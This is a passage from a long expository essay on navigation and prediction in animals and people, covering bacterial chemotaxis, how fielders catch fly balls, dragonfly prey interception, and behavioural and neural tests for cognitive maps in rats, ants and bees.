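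Earlier models had produced exact adaptation, but only if the reaction rates matched one another precisely. Barkai and Leibler took a detailed model that adapted perfectly and randomly doubled or halved every rate and concentration. Over 80% of the altered models still came within 15% of perfect adaptation, although their adaptation time varied much more. Alon, Surette and colleagues (1999) then tested this in living bacteria by changing the amounts of the proteins involved. The cells' usual behaviour and adaptation time changed greatly, but the precision of their adaptation did not. This is strong evidence for the feedback mechanism, because changing the protein amounts should have upset any precise matching of rates.

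The mechanism is a form of integral control, with methylation serving as the running total, as in the improved thermostat. According to *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, a controller of this kind measures how fast the concentration is changing while smoothing out rapid fluctuations. The activity of the two enzymes determines how far back the comparison reaches. A cell with more CheR adapts faster, so it has a shorter memory. Too short a memory would make the cell respond to chance variations in how many molecules hit its receptors, while too long a memory would make it compare its surroundings with places it left long ago.

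Exact adaptation doesn't fully explain how well the cell navigates. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014) point out in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis* that each turn affects what the cell senses next. A cell that keeps swimming toward food keeps meeting higher concentrations, so its receptors may never return to their resting activity.

The cell therefore stores a chemical record of recent concentrations. This record arguably meets the minimal conditions for representation, including the possibility of error, since molecules with no food value may bind to the same receptors. But it isn't a map of the food, because nothing in it corresponds to a direction. Two cells on opposite sides of a drop of sugar can have identical methylation, and even after a long series of successful runs, the next tumble points the cell at random.

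### The cue in a fly ball

A fielder running to catch a high ball has to reach a place where the ball has not yet arrived. In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman found a cue that makes it unnecessary for the fielder to simulate the ball's flight. *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is* describes a later proposal, made by Saxberg in 1987, in which fielders perceive the ball's initial speed and direction, use them in an inner simulation of its flight, and run to the predicted landing point.

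Ignore air resistance, and suppose that the ball starts and lands at the fielder's eye height. It travels horizontally at a constant speed v and lands after T seconds. Its height at time t is (g/2) × t × (T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 m/s². A fielder standing at the landing point is at a horizontal distance of v(T − t) from the ball. The tangent of the ball's elevation angle is its height divided by this distance:

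tan(elevation) = (g/2) × t × (T − t) / (v × (T − t)) = gt/(2v)

The time remaining, T − t, cancels out, so the tangent grows steadily. At v = 20 m/s, it grows by 9.81/40, or about 0.245, every second.

Suppose the flight lasts four seconds, so the ball lands 80 metres away. For a fielder 10 metres too far back, the distance to the ball is 20(4 − t) + 10 metres. For one 10 metres too close, it is 20(4 − t) − 10 metres. The tangents are then:

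| Time | At the landing point | 10 m too far back | 10 m too close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| 2 seconds | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 3 seconds | 0.74 | 0.49 | 1.47 |

For the fielder who is too far back, the tangent grows by 0.21 in the first second, 0.18 in the next and 0.10 in the third. For the fielder who is too close, it grows faster and faster until the ball passes overhead. *Plant Bioinspired Ecological Robotics* calls the change in this growth rate optical acceleration. The fielder should run forward if it is negative and backward if it is positive.

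The cue also works while the fielder is running. If the fielder who is 10 metres too far back runs forward at 2.5 m/s, fielder and ball will reach the landing point together. The distance between them is then 22.5(4 − t) metres, so the tangent again grows steadily, by 0.218 a second. A fielder who keeps adjusting speed so that the tangent grows at a constant rate can therefore meet the ball without knowing where or when it will land. Psychologists call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

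### Fielders on film and in virtual reality

Air resistance can shorten the flight of a well-hit baseball by up to 40%. In *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, McLeod and Dienes (1996) tested whether Chapman's idea still holds with air resistance by filming six skilled catchers running forward or backward for balls from a machine 45 metres away. The catchers kept the optical acceleration close to zero. In a sample of 42 successful catches, it differed reliably from zero in only three. On long runs the catchers accelerated all the way, and on short ones they sped up and then slowed down, rather than running at the constant speed Chapman had suggested. These continual corrections allow the strategy to work even when the ball's path is not a parabola.

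The catchers were still moving when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to run. When the machine sent the ball higher, giving them more time to cover a similar distance, they ran more slowly and again arrived just as it did. McLeod and Dienes argued that a fielder who knew the landing point would have gone there and waited. But a fielder who predicted both the place and the time could also arrive just in time, by dividing the distance left by the time left and running at that speed.

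The machine fired every ball straight toward the catcher. For balls that also travel to one side, McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser proposed in 1995 that fielders run so that the ball's image moves in a straight line. If the image has risen two units for every unit it has moved sideways, the fielder runs to keep that ratio. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) call this strategy linear optical trajectory. McLeod, Reed and Dienes proposed instead that fielders control the upward and sideways movements separately. Their simulated fielder followed paths indistinguishable from those of real fielders.

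The rival theories predict similar running paths to the catch when a ball flies normally, so *Catching fly balls in virtual reality* (Fink, Foo and Warren, 2009) tested them with flights that can't occur in nature. Eight university baseball players and four softball players wore headsets and ran freely around a 40-by-40-foot space while a computer altered the vertical motion of some virtual balls in mid-flight. A fielder who had calculated the landing point from the first part of the flight should have kept running toward it. One who was keeping the ball's image on a straight line should have changed both sideways and forward or backward movement, since that rule links them. One who was cancelling optical acceleration should have changed speed only forward or backward. The players' movements fitted this last strategy, according to Brown University (2010), where the experiment took place.

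The strategy requires the fielder to watch the ball, and a famous catch seems to contradict it. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on the ball, ran to the fence and caught it over his shoulder. According to Brown University's account, the catch is famous because fielders rarely do this, and Mays may also have been lucky. A more serious difficulty is that the experiment is evidence against a single prediction made early in the flight, but not clearly against one that the fielder keeps revising, because a revised prediction would also change when the ball's motion changed.

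### A test with altered gravity

Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, worked out how a fielder of this second kind might run. Their model estimates the remaining flight time from visual signals and two constants, the ball's size and the strength of gravity. At the start of the flight, the estimate is

time left = 2 × size × rate of rise / (g × angular size)

A football 0.22 metres wide and 40 metres away has an angular size of 0.0055 radians. If its elevation is rising at 0.43 radians a second, the formula gives 3.5 seconds as the time left. Related formulas give the landing place. The model fielder tries to run at a speed equal to the distance left divided by the time left, and revises both estimates as it runs.

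Aguado and López-Moliner say that under normal gravity, as in Fink's experiment, their model's paths are almost indistinguishable from those of a fielder who cancels optical acceleration. Changing gravity makes it possible to tell them apart. If gravity is 10% stronger than a fielder in their model assumes, the fielder will expect a 3.5-second flight to last 3.85 seconds, because a ball rising that fast would normally stay up longer. A fielder who only cancels optical acceleration doesn't use a value for gravity, so they can't make this mistake.

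The data came from the movements of 11 people in virtual-reality headsets, who ran to where they thought a ball would land and pressed a button when they thought it had arrived. Gravity was normal, 10% weaker or 10% stronger. The predictive model reproduced how the runners' paths changed with gravity, but the optical rule didn't, even with extra adjustable parameters. The best fit came from assuming that people combined the simulated gravity with Earth's, giving Earth's a weight of about 19%. With that mixture, the 3.5-second flight would look like one of 3.56 seconds. The change in paths is stronger evidence than the runners' speeds, which both models described well. The predictive model accounted for 98% of the variation in sideways speed and the optical one for 94%.

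But the task may have encouraged prediction. The ball disappeared for the last tenth of its flight, participants never found out whether they had succeeded, and the landing point was only three metres from where they started. An experienced fielder on a long run might rely more on the optical cue. Aguado and López-Moliner also don't conclude that the brain must store a value for gravity. A combination of visual signals could indicate how strong gravity is in the simulation, and they lean toward treating the constant as a description of what vision can achieve.

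People can predict a ball's flight when they have to. In *Catching What We Can't See*, participants used a computer mouse to intercept simulated fly balls, some of which disappeared before landing. Hiding the ball, like covering the vehicle's lamp, removes the signal that the optical rule needs. According to a review of this work, *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture*, participants who had not yet seen flights with altered gravity made the errors expected of people who assume normal gravity. When the ball stayed visible, their movements showed signs of both prediction and feedback.

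Fielders also have to judge whether they can reach a ball. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, found that optical acceleration cancellation does not explain these judgements. A fielder may therefore use one kind of information to decide whether to run and another to steer.

### Dragonflies that turn before they see the need

Dragonflies that hunt from a perch catch their prey in 83% to 97% of attempts, according to *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies*. They fly toward where the prey will be, which they can do without predicting the meeting point. Sailors know that two ships will collide if the bearing from one to the other stays constant while the distance shrinks. Suppose a fly is 60 centimetres north of a dragonfly and heading east at 1.5 m/s. If the dragonfly moves east at the same speed while also moving north at 2 m/s, the fly stays due north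 of it and they meet after 0.3 seconds. The dragonfly only has to correct its course when the fly's bearing starts to change. Under proportional navigation, a rule engineers use for guided missiles, the pursuer turns at a rate proportional to how fast the bearing changes.

Robert Olberg's early studies suggested that dragonflies do something similar, steering to keep the prey's image still on the eye. In *Guidance laws underlying prey capture in the dragonfly*, Anthony Leonardo remarked that nobody had yet measured how the head moves during the flight. In his laboratory, Matteo Mischiati, Leonardo and colleagues then measured it by putting small markers on dragonflies' heads and bodies and tracking them as they chased artificial prey. They published their results in *Nature* in December 2014.

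The University of Maryland's *Alumnus Matteo Mischiati is lead author of sensorimotor control study in Nature* reports that the dragonflies turned even when the prey flew steadily. Many of these turns lined up the dragonfly's body with the prey's flight path. If the dragonflies had been reacting only to movements of the image, they should have turned mainly when the prey changed course.

Every such turn would swing the eyes and shift the image, even though the prey had done nothing unexpected. The dragonfly prevents most of this by rotating its head the other way. Mischiati, Lin and colleagues reported in *Active head control and its role in steering during dragonfly interception flights* that the prey's direction drifted by 13° relative to the body but only 5° relative to the head.

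The head compensates for the body's rotation within about 4 milliseconds, whereas a dragonfly takes about 50 milliseconds to respond to a turn by its prey. If the body rotated at 200° a second and the head's response took 50 milliseconds because it relied on visual feedback, the prey's image would drift by 10°. The dragonfly holds the image in a sharp-sighted region of the eye about 8° by 16°, so that drift would take a centred image out of the region. With a lag of 4 milliseconds, the image drifts by less than one degree.

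Mischiati and colleagues concluded that dragonflies use models of how their bodies respond to commands and of how the prey is moving, and use vision mainly to detect events these models did not predict. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), which runs the researchers' laboratory, compares these models to the internal models that guide human behaviour. Combes (2015) called this the first example of such predictions in an invertebrate in the commentary *Dragonflies predict and plan their hunts*.

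The head movements are too fast for vision to cause them, though a fast sense of the body's rotation might still contribute. Delay is less decisive as a general argument for internal models. *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control* (Bingham, 2021) describes controllers for reaching that stay stable despite neural delays, without an internal model, because they use information about time instead of distance. But a stable controller can still respond late, so this result doesn't explain how a dragonfly's head moves almost in step with its body.

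Recordings from dragonfly neurons provide separate evidence of prediction. In *A predictive focus of gain modulation encodes target trajectories in insect vision*, Wiederman, Fabian and colleagues (2017) found neurons that become more sensitive to a small target just ahead of its recent path and less sensitive elsewhere. If the target is hidden for a moment, the sensitive region spreads forward. This amounts to a brief prediction of where the target will reappear, although the recordings alone don't show that the dragonfly uses it to steer.

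A dragonfly that predicts can also use simple rules. Lin and Leonardo (2017), in *Heuristic Rules Underlying Dragonfly Prey Selection and Interception*, studied what happens before takeoff. The perched dragonfly turns its head toward a passing insect and tracks it for about 300 milliseconds. It tends to take off only if the insect's apparent size and speed together fall within a certain range, and it times its takeoff to when the insect will be overhead. It probably doesn't measure the insect's distance by moving its head, because to distinguish an insect at 35 centimetres from one at 60, it would have to detect a difference of about 10° a second during a head movement of about 1,000° a second.

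Once in the air, the dragonfly tries to keep the prey overhead, its body in line with the prey's path, and the prey's image in the sharp-sighted region of its eyes. It then only has to match the prey's speed and climb towards it. The evidence is for internal models of how the dragonfly's body and its prey move, and nothing in these experiments requires a map of the surroundings.

Other predators solve similar problems differently, so results from one species are a poor guide to the mechanism in another. Fabian, Sumner and colleagues (2018), in *Interception by two predatory fly species is explained by a proportional navigation feedback controller*, found that proportional navigation, a simple reactive rule, is enough to account for the flights of a robber fly and a killer fly. *Fish couple forecasting with feedback control to chase and capture moving prey* found that the data fit best if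 fish make separate forecasts of their own movement and the target's. In *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior*, people chasing an opponent sometimes turned before the opponent did, or when the opponent didn't turn at all, which a purely reactive rule can't explain.

### Why a good fit does not settle the mechanism

The dragonfly's flight path alone wouldn't have revealed its predictions. *Flight of the dragonflies and damselflies* reports that, across hundreds of captures, the paths resembled proportional navigation no more closely than they resembled several other guidance strategies. Researchers had to measure the head and body separately to show that the insect was compensating for its own turns in advance.

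A fielder's path is ambiguous in the same way. Aguado and López-Moliner discuss a simulated catcher that Belousov and colleagues designed in 2016 to make the best use of uncertain observations. It switches between reacting and predicting depending on its uncertainty and the ball's flight time. That work, *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, concludes that an ideal planner may move just as a simple rule would require. So even if a fielder's run fits optical acceleration cancellation, the fielder may still have a model of the ball's flight.

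It is reasonable by default not to posit a model that explains nothing extra. This works well for the robber fly, but it is less persuasive for people, who can intercept a hidden ball and so must have some way to predict its flight. Whether they also use it when they can see the ball is an open question.

Biologists can say more about *E. coli* because they know which proteins carry the memory and can change the amount of each one. Alon and colleagues did this, which altered the mechanism itself and not just what the cell sensed. Nobody has done the equivalent with a fielder, which would mean changing only the expected strength of gravity in the fielder's brain and checking whether the fielder ran differently to a visible ball.

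## Behavioural tests for cognitive maps in rats, ants and bees

Unlike a fielder watching a ball or a dragonfly chasing prey, a rat looking for food around several corners can't sense its target, and neither can a bee flying home from a field hundreds of metres away. For about eighty years, psychologists and biologists have tried to find out whether such animals have a cognitive map.

### What a test has to rule out

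A map can supply routes its user has never travelled, so experimenters test for one by putting animals where their usual route is no help and seeing whether they still head for the target. An animal that does so may have a map, or it may be using a simpler method.

*Cognitive Maps, Time and Causality* (O'Keefe, 1994) describes two simpler strategies. In guidance, an animal moves so that a chosen feature, such as a mountain, looks larger. In orientation, a particular stimulus triggers a particular movement, such as turning left at the corner. An animal can also remember the panorama around its target and move so that its current view becomes more like the remembered one. It can also use path integration, in which it sums its own movements to keep track of the direction and distance home.

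| Test | What an animal with a map could do | What else could produce the same behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Block the usual route | Choose another path that leads to the target | A beacon near the target, or path integration |
| Offer a shortcut between two known places | Take it at the first attempt | A landmark visible from both places, or path integration |
| Carry the animal to a new starting point | Head for the target from there | A remembered panorama, or a familiar landmark that the animal associates with a direction |

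Carrying an animal in a closed box is a good way to rule out path integration, because the animal doesn't make the movements it would need to sum. But if the release site is familiar, the experimenter still has to rule out that the animal is steering by what it sees there.

### Tolman's rats

In 1930 the American psychologist Edward Tolman and his student Charles Honzik reported an experiment on hungry rats in a maze with 14 choice points. Some rats found food at the end every day and made fewer and fewer wrong turns. Others found none for the first ten days and improved much less. When the experimenters began putting food there on the eleventh day, these rats did about as well as the first group by the twelfth. They had evidently been learning about the maze without a reward, which psychologists call latent learning.

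O'Keefe's theory that animals build maps out of curiosity and use them when a need arises would explain latent learning. But the rats could also have learned which turn led to which corridor, and had no reason to hurry to the end until there was food. Latent learning shows that rats store more than they currently use, but it doesn't show that they store it as a map.

Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish looked for a map more directly in 1946. They trained 56 female rats to cross a table and follow a single path, which turned left and then twice right before it reached food. A lamp behind the food was the only light in the room. They then blocked the path and added 18 new ones radiating from the table. They didn't count choices of the six shorter paths on the far side, and let rats that took one choose again. Of the 53 rats that chose a path, 19 (36%) took path 6, which led almost straight to where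 the food had been. If the rats had chosen at random among the 12 paths that counted, only four or five would have taken it.

Tolman made this "sunburst maze" famous in his 1948 paper *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*, where he proposed that the brain turns incoming signals into a tentative map that determines what the animal does. Psychologists often treat the paper as the start of explanations based on inner representations. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that this interpretation reads later psychology into Tolman's paper.

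Other researchers have rarely obtained the same result. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 13 published studies, including the original, covering 47 experiments on rats, squirrel monkeys and people. Subjects preferred the shortcut in only 17% of the experiments. They preferred a path right beside the blocked one in 32%, and had no clear preference in 26%. In one circular version of the maze, a new path led straight to the lamp and the food's location, but most rats chose paths beside the old route, which led away from both.

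A tendency to approach the lamp does not explain the original result well. When later experimenters moved the lamp, rats did not follow it, although people in virtual versions of the maze often did. Path integration doesn't fit well either. Because it is imprecise, rats relying on it should have chosen the paths next to the shortcut more often than chance, but Tolman's rats chose them less often. Duvelle and Grieves conclude that none of several other oddities, such as the rats' breeding and their earlier training in another maze, accounts for the difference.

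The failed replications are weak evidence that rats have no map. The new paths appeared only on the day of the test, and rats often respond to novelty by exploring or becoming anxious. In one replication, 53% of the rats never chose a path. People don't reliably take the shortcut either. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension* (Wilson and Wilson, 2018), participants without a distinctive cue near the goal did not choose the corridor that led most directly to it. But Duvelle and Grieves report that the group that had taken the shortcut most often was no better than the others at pointing from the table to the goal, so someone can know where a place is and still not choose the path that leads there.

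### How a desert ant finds its nest

Desert ants are a simpler test case because they live on open ground, where a researcher can record every turn. *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011) reports that these ants travel more than ten thousand times their body length from the nest and return accurately to a small hole. They use the sky to tell direction and measure the distance they walk. Path integration combines the two into a home vector, an estimate of the nest's distance and direction.

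Suppose an ant leaves its nest, walks 30 metres east, 48 metres north and 10 metres west, and then finds food. It is now 20 metres east and 48 metres north of the nest, so its home vector is 20 metres west and 48 metres south. By Pythagoras, the straight walk home is √(20² + 48²) = 52 metres, although the ant walked 88 metres to reach the food. The ant can keep track of its home vector without remembering the three legs, by updating two running totals as it walks, one for east and west and one for north and south.

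Researchers test this by catching an ant at the food and releasing it somewhere else. If they carry this ant 100 metres east, the nest will be 120 metres west and 48 metres south of it. But its home vector is still 20 metres west and 48 metres south, so an ant that relies on it will walk 52 metres and end up 100 metres east of the nest. Desert ants released on unfamiliar ground do follow their home vector like this, then search in loops around the place where the nest should have been.

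The test shows that the ant sets its course from its own movements, not from a smell or sound coming from the nest. It doesn't show that the ant lacks a map, because a map of familiar ground wouldn't help on unfamiliar ground. On familiar ground, an ant that recognises a landmark on its route walks in the direction it has learned to take from there, even when its home vector points elsewhere.

In 2006 Matthias Wittlinger, Rüdiger Wehner and Harald Wolf published an experiment on how ants measure distance. They trained ants to walk 10 metres along a channel from the nest to a feeder. At the feeder, they glued pig bristles to some ants' legs as stilts and cut other ants' legs down to stumps. They then put the ants in a second channel and measured how far each one walked before it started to search for the nest. Ants with normal legs walked about 10.2 metres, ants on stilts about 15.3 metres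 and ants on stumps about 5.8 metres.

The stilts lengthened each stride, so a similar number of steps carried the ants too far. When the altered ants later made the whole trip, out and back, on their new legs, they began searching at about the right distance, because their stride was the same in both directions. The results are strong evidence that the ants measure distance by something like counting steps. Ants that measured it by time or effort would not be expected to miss by so much.

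### Whether the home vector represents home

The home vector meets the minimal conditions for representation better than a thermostat's bent strip does. It carries information about where the nest is, the ant uses it to get there, and it can be wrong, as it was for the displaced ants and the ants on stilts. It also guides the ant when the ant can't sense the nest, so it isn't a nest detector.

One could object that the vector is only an instruction to walk 52 metres in a certain direction. On Ruth Millikan's account, it can be both an instruction and a description, and she has suggested that insects have only representations of this kind. The philosopher Michael Rescorla replied that current science separates information from motivation in honeybees. But Dhein (2023), in *The cognitive map debate in insects*, points out that Rescorla relied on researchers who think bees have maps, and left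 out rival models that don't separate the two as cleanly.

Ants can at least reuse the vector. In Cruse and Wehner's account, an ant that finds a good food source stores the vector between nest and food for later trips. It walks out until its running total matches the stored vector, then walks back until the total is zero.

A home vector holds less information than a map because it relates only two places, the nest and the ant's present position. An ant with only a home vector can't work out how to get from one bush to another.

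### Radar tracks of displaced bees

In 1990, Rüdiger Wehner and Randolf Menzel agreed that neither ants nor honeybees have a cognitive map. Menzel later changed his mind about bees. The biologist James Gould had claimed in 1986 that bees take novel shortcuts between feeding sites. Several groups then found such shortcuts only when prominent landmarks at one site were visible from the other. These researchers could usually see only which way a bee departed, but by 2005 Menzel's group could follow whole flights by radar.

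In *Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory* (2005), Menzel, Greggers and colleagues caught bees as they left the hive or a feeder and released them somewhere else. A bee caught at the feeder first flew straight in the direction that would have taken it home from the feeder, much as a displaced ant does. It then flew slowly, changing direction often. Finally it flew fast and straight, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive. These last flights began on all sides of the hive, too far away for the bee to see either place.

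Menzel and colleagues argued that this met two essential criteria for a map-like memory, because bees could set a course from any point in their familiar area and could choose between at least two goals. A home vector can't explain the final flights, because the bee had already flown it and ended up in the wrong place. But the bees had spent days flying around this area and might have learned which way to fly from each of several landmarks.

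### A model without a map

Cruse and Wehner built a simulated insect to see how much such separate memories could explain. It has a running total for path integration, a stored vector for each food source, and a set of landmarks, each with a direction to fly from it. Nothing in the network relates one landmark to another. Units for motivation, such as going out or coming home, determine which memories are active. When a landmark comes into range, its direction overrides path integration.

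This insect can take a shortcut that it has never travelled. Suppose food source A is 30 metres east of the nest and B is 40 metres north. The insect has visited both, but always from the nest. It arrives at A, finds no food, and is now motivated to go to B. Path integration compares the stored vector for B with the running total of 30 metres east. The difference is 30 metres west and 40 metres north, so the insect travels 50 metres straight to B.

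The network never compares the two stored vectors, so the insect can work out the way from A to B only once it has travelled to A, not while it is still in the nest. If someone carried the insect 100 metres east from A before it set off for B, it would miss B by 100 metres. A shortcut is therefore much better evidence for a map if the animal was first moved without its path integration registering the move.

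The 2005 bees had been in that situation, and the simulated insect reproduces most of their behaviour. It flies the direction and distance given by its vector, searches, meets a familiar landmark and follows the direction stored with that landmark. The bees that went to the feeder first are harder to explain. Cruse and Wehner suppose that the motivations for going out and for coming home alternated in these bees, and they admit they can't say why.

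They argued that if a network without a map is enough, researchers can drop the more complex hypothesis of a map. But they had to add an assumption for the feeder-first bees, and the number of separate memories grows with the number of places from which bees can get home. The model does show that the 2005 flights did not prove that bees have a map.

### Bees with the wrong time

The model, unlike a map, predicts that a bee whose inner clock is wrong will make the same error with every direction it has stored relative to the sun. In the model, landmark memories are compass directions, and a bee's main compass is the sun. Because the sun moves, the bee has to allow for the time of day. To fly south, a bee in Europe heads toward the sun at noon and keeps it on its right at six in the evening. If its clock is six hours slow, it will fly toward the evening sun, roughly west.

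In *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*, Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014) anaesthetised bees for six hours to slow their internal clocks, then released them away from the feeder. In the first experiment, where the skyline was almost flat, the first straight flights of the treated bees pointed about 62° clockwise of those of untreated bees, as expected if both groups were using the sun. But after the bees had noticed their mistake, the treated ones got home about as well as the others. 19 of the 24 treated bees returned to the hive, compared with 11 of the 13 untreated ones, and there was no evidence that their homing flights took longer or covered more ground.

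With so few bees, the experiment could have missed a small effect. The researchers calculated that their results favoured "no effect on the proportion returning" by about 3.5 to 1 over an alternative that allowed any effect up to a devastating one. When the alternative was limited to effects of at most 20%, the ratio was only 1.05 to 1. But an error of 62° should have more than a small effect, because even a bee that kept getting fresh directions from landmarks would spiral in toward the hive along a path about twice as long as the straight one. The result is good evidence that the later flights didn't depend on directions stored relative to the sun.

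Cheeseman's result is weaker evidence for a map, because bees can use landmarks without one. *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* (Cheung, Collett and colleagues, 2014) makes this objection. Insects can steer without a compass by comparing what they see with remembered views. A bee that remembers how the horizon looked when it was facing the hive can turn until its current view matches that memory as closely as possible, then fly in that direction. An error in its internal clock doesn't affect this method. According to the paper, Cheeseman's argument assumes that the terrain can tell a bee where it is but can't guide it home without a map, and there is no reason to believe that.

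Cheung and colleagues reconstructed the skyline at the site from satellite maps and photographs, at about the resolution of a bee's eye. They compared the views from two release sites with the view from the feeder towards the hive. At both sites, the best match was close to the true direction of the hive. They also suggested that the anaesthetic might have erased the home vector instead of shifting it. The direction in which a slow clock would have sent the bees was also the direction of the feeder, and at least 8 of the 24 treated bees in the first experiment flew there first.

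The objection is strongest for Cheeseman's second experiment, where a line of bushes was visible. Both reconstructed release sites were from that experiment, and there even the treated bees made no initial error. In the first experiment the skyline rose by no more than 2°, about the limit of what a bee can resolve. Cheung and colleagues point out that a bee could still have used patterns on the ground, but they didn't show that these patterns would have been enough.

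### Where the dispute stands

Menzel's group has since studied bees that learn about food from other bees. A returning forager performs a "waggle dance", which gives the direction and distance of the food. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, caught bees that had followed a dance and released them at distant sites. The bees first flew the direction and distance given by the dance, but their searches then tended toward the true location of the food. If the dance were only a flight instruction, they should have searched around the place where that first flight ended.

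This is harder to explain without a map than the homing flights were. The bees hadn't been to the feeder, so they had no remembered view that they linked with food there and hadn't learned to fly to it from any landmark. They could still have managed without a full map. Suppose a bee recognises a landmark and remembers that the hive is 300 metres west of it, while the dance put the food 400 metres north of the hive. The bee could add these two stored vectors to get a flight of 500 metres to the north-west, but Cruse and Wehner's network can't do that addition. Unless something at the feeder attracted the bees, their memories are more integrated than that model allows.

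Two more recent studies suggest that bees connect the dance with what they know of the landscape. Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025) trained dancers to a feeder along a gravel road, then took the bees that had followed the dances to two other sites and released them. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Honeybees Use Dance Communication to Form Expectations of Landscape* (2025), the bees flew straighter where there was a similar path and searched more widely where there wasn't. The researchers conclude that the bees expected the road. This would require a memory that links a direction and distance from the hive with what lies there, though that memory might cover only the area around the hive.

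Bees measure how far they have flown by how fast the scene streams past them. A narrow tunnel makes the scene stream faster, so bees that fly through one usually dance as if they had flown much further. The other study, a 2024 preprint titled *Landmark knowledge overrides optic flow in honeybee waggle dance distance estimation*, reports that this error disappeared in bees that had explored the area and could partly see it through the tunnel's mesh roof. The ants on stilts had no way to make this correction in their channel.

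Some findings from researchers outside the two camps are compatible with either kind of memory. Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, showed that walking bumblebees can store several vectors at once and recall them at a familiar place. They call this a requirement for a mental map made of vectors, but Cruse and Wehner's model also stores several vectors. AlphaGalileo's *Honey bees navigate more precisely than previously thought* reports that when Rachel Stentiford and colleagues followed honeybees with a drone in 2026, each bee kept to its own route to within a few degrees. Both route memory and a map used by an animal with settled habits would produce this.

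Patel and colleagues describe the existence of cognitive maps in insects as highly contentious. Dhein argues that the dispute comes from different standards of evidence rather than a confused definition. Both sides largely agree that an insect with a map would combine its memories into one representation that it can consult when deciding where to go. Their standards of evidence differ because they have different aims, methods and favourite animals. Wehner worked mainly on ants and tried to explain their behaviour by combining simple routines. Menzel put more weight on what bees learn.

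On the evidence so far, neither a single home vector nor a list of landmarks with sun-compass directions is enough to explain what bees do. It is still unclear whether the additional memory is one map of the whole familiar area. Menzel's proposal has moved somewhat closer to his critics' view. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (Menzel, 2023) describes a network of remembered aerial pictures, each associated with compass directions. His critics also think that bees remember views, but they doubt that the views are linked.

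### What a path can show

An animal that takes a novel shortcut isn't just repeating a sequence of turns. If it had first been carried in a closed box, path integration from its last known position can't explain the shortcut either. If there is also no beacon or helpful view, the animal must be combining stored information about several places, though that information need not be in the form of a map.

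One alternative is a graph, a set of places with a stored direction and distance for each link between them. Suppose a rat knows that a tree is 300 metres east of its nest, and that a pond is 400 metres north of the tree. It can add the two links and head straight from the nest to the pond, 500 metres away and 37° east of north. Whether that counts as using a map depends on the definition. O'Keefe describes a cognitive map as a set of places linked by distance and direction, so the graph qualifies. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* reports that most investigators require all the places to lie in a single coordinate system, and treats a looser collection of vectors as an intermediate case.

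A graph differs from a map because its links need not be consistent with one another. Suppose the rat also knows another way to the pond, by a rock that is 400 metres north of the nest and 300 metres west of the pond, but it misjudges the distance to the rock as 500 metres. Adding these links puts the pond 31° east of north. A rat with a graph might therefore head in different directions for the same pond, depending on which links it used. On a single map the pond has only one position, so even an inaccurate map would give the same direction each time. This difference in behaviour could distinguish a graph from a map, though detecting a difference of six degrees would take many trials.

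In *Navigating image space* (2025), the vision scientist Andrew Glennerster uses a mistake of his own as evidence against maps. Two lifts at Reading station open onto almost identical views but face opposite ways, and for a long time he regularly came out and walked in the wrong direction. He concludes that he was relying on a policy, with each view triggering the next action, because a map would have worked equally well whether or not the views were alike.

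However, a person with an accurate map can still turn the wrong way if they are mistaken about which way they are facing. The familiar view might have reset Glennerster's sense of direction and caused this kind of error. His wrong turn doesn't show which explanation is right, because it doesn't reveal which direction his brain registered as the doors opened.

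## Recordings from brains that track place, heading and goal

Researchers can measure which direction a rat's or fly's brain registers, though nobody did this for Glennerster as the lift doors opened. Recordings can identify particular cells whose activity varies with the animal's place, heading or goal, whereas its behaviour only suggests what it may have stored. An experimenter can then switch those cells on or off.

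### Cells that respond to place and direction

In 1971 John O'Keefe and his student Jonathan Dostrovsky published recordings from the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in the brain. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, they implanted electrodes in 23 rats and recorded from 76 positions in the hippocampus while each rat explored a platform measuring 24 by 36 centimetres. Cells at some positions fired while the rat walked, ate or groomed, but cells at eight positions responded fully only when the rat was on a particular part of the platform. Neuroscientists now call such cells place cells.

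A smell in one corner of such a small platform could have made a cell fire. O'Keefe and Nadel (1979) describe a later experiment in a T-shaped maze that had only four cues to location. The experimenters turned the cues and the maze together between trials, so nothing else in the room showed where the goal was. When they removed some of the cues, one type of place cell fired less or stopped firing, while a second type fired more. The second type fired everywhere when all the cues were gone. Some cells fired most strongly when a rat sniffed at a place where something familiar was missing or something new had appeared, which suggests that the rat had stored what belonged there.

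Head-direction cells, in a neighbouring part of the brain, fire when the animal faces a certain way, wherever it is. In 2005 May-Britt and Edvard Moser discovered grid cells, each of which fires at many places that form the corners of equilateral triangles covering the floor. The Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2014) announced a prize for O'Keefe and the Mosers and called their discovery an "inner GPS". According to Nordic Life Science's *The Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine 2014*, the Assembly concluded that the three laureates had solved the problem of how the brain creates a map of its surroundings.

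### The hippocampus as a cognitive map

O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel had argued for such a map in their 1978 book *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. They proposed that the hippocampus stores places together with the distances and directions between them, which the animal works out from its own movements as it explores. With this map, the animal could head toward or away from a place it couldn't perceive.

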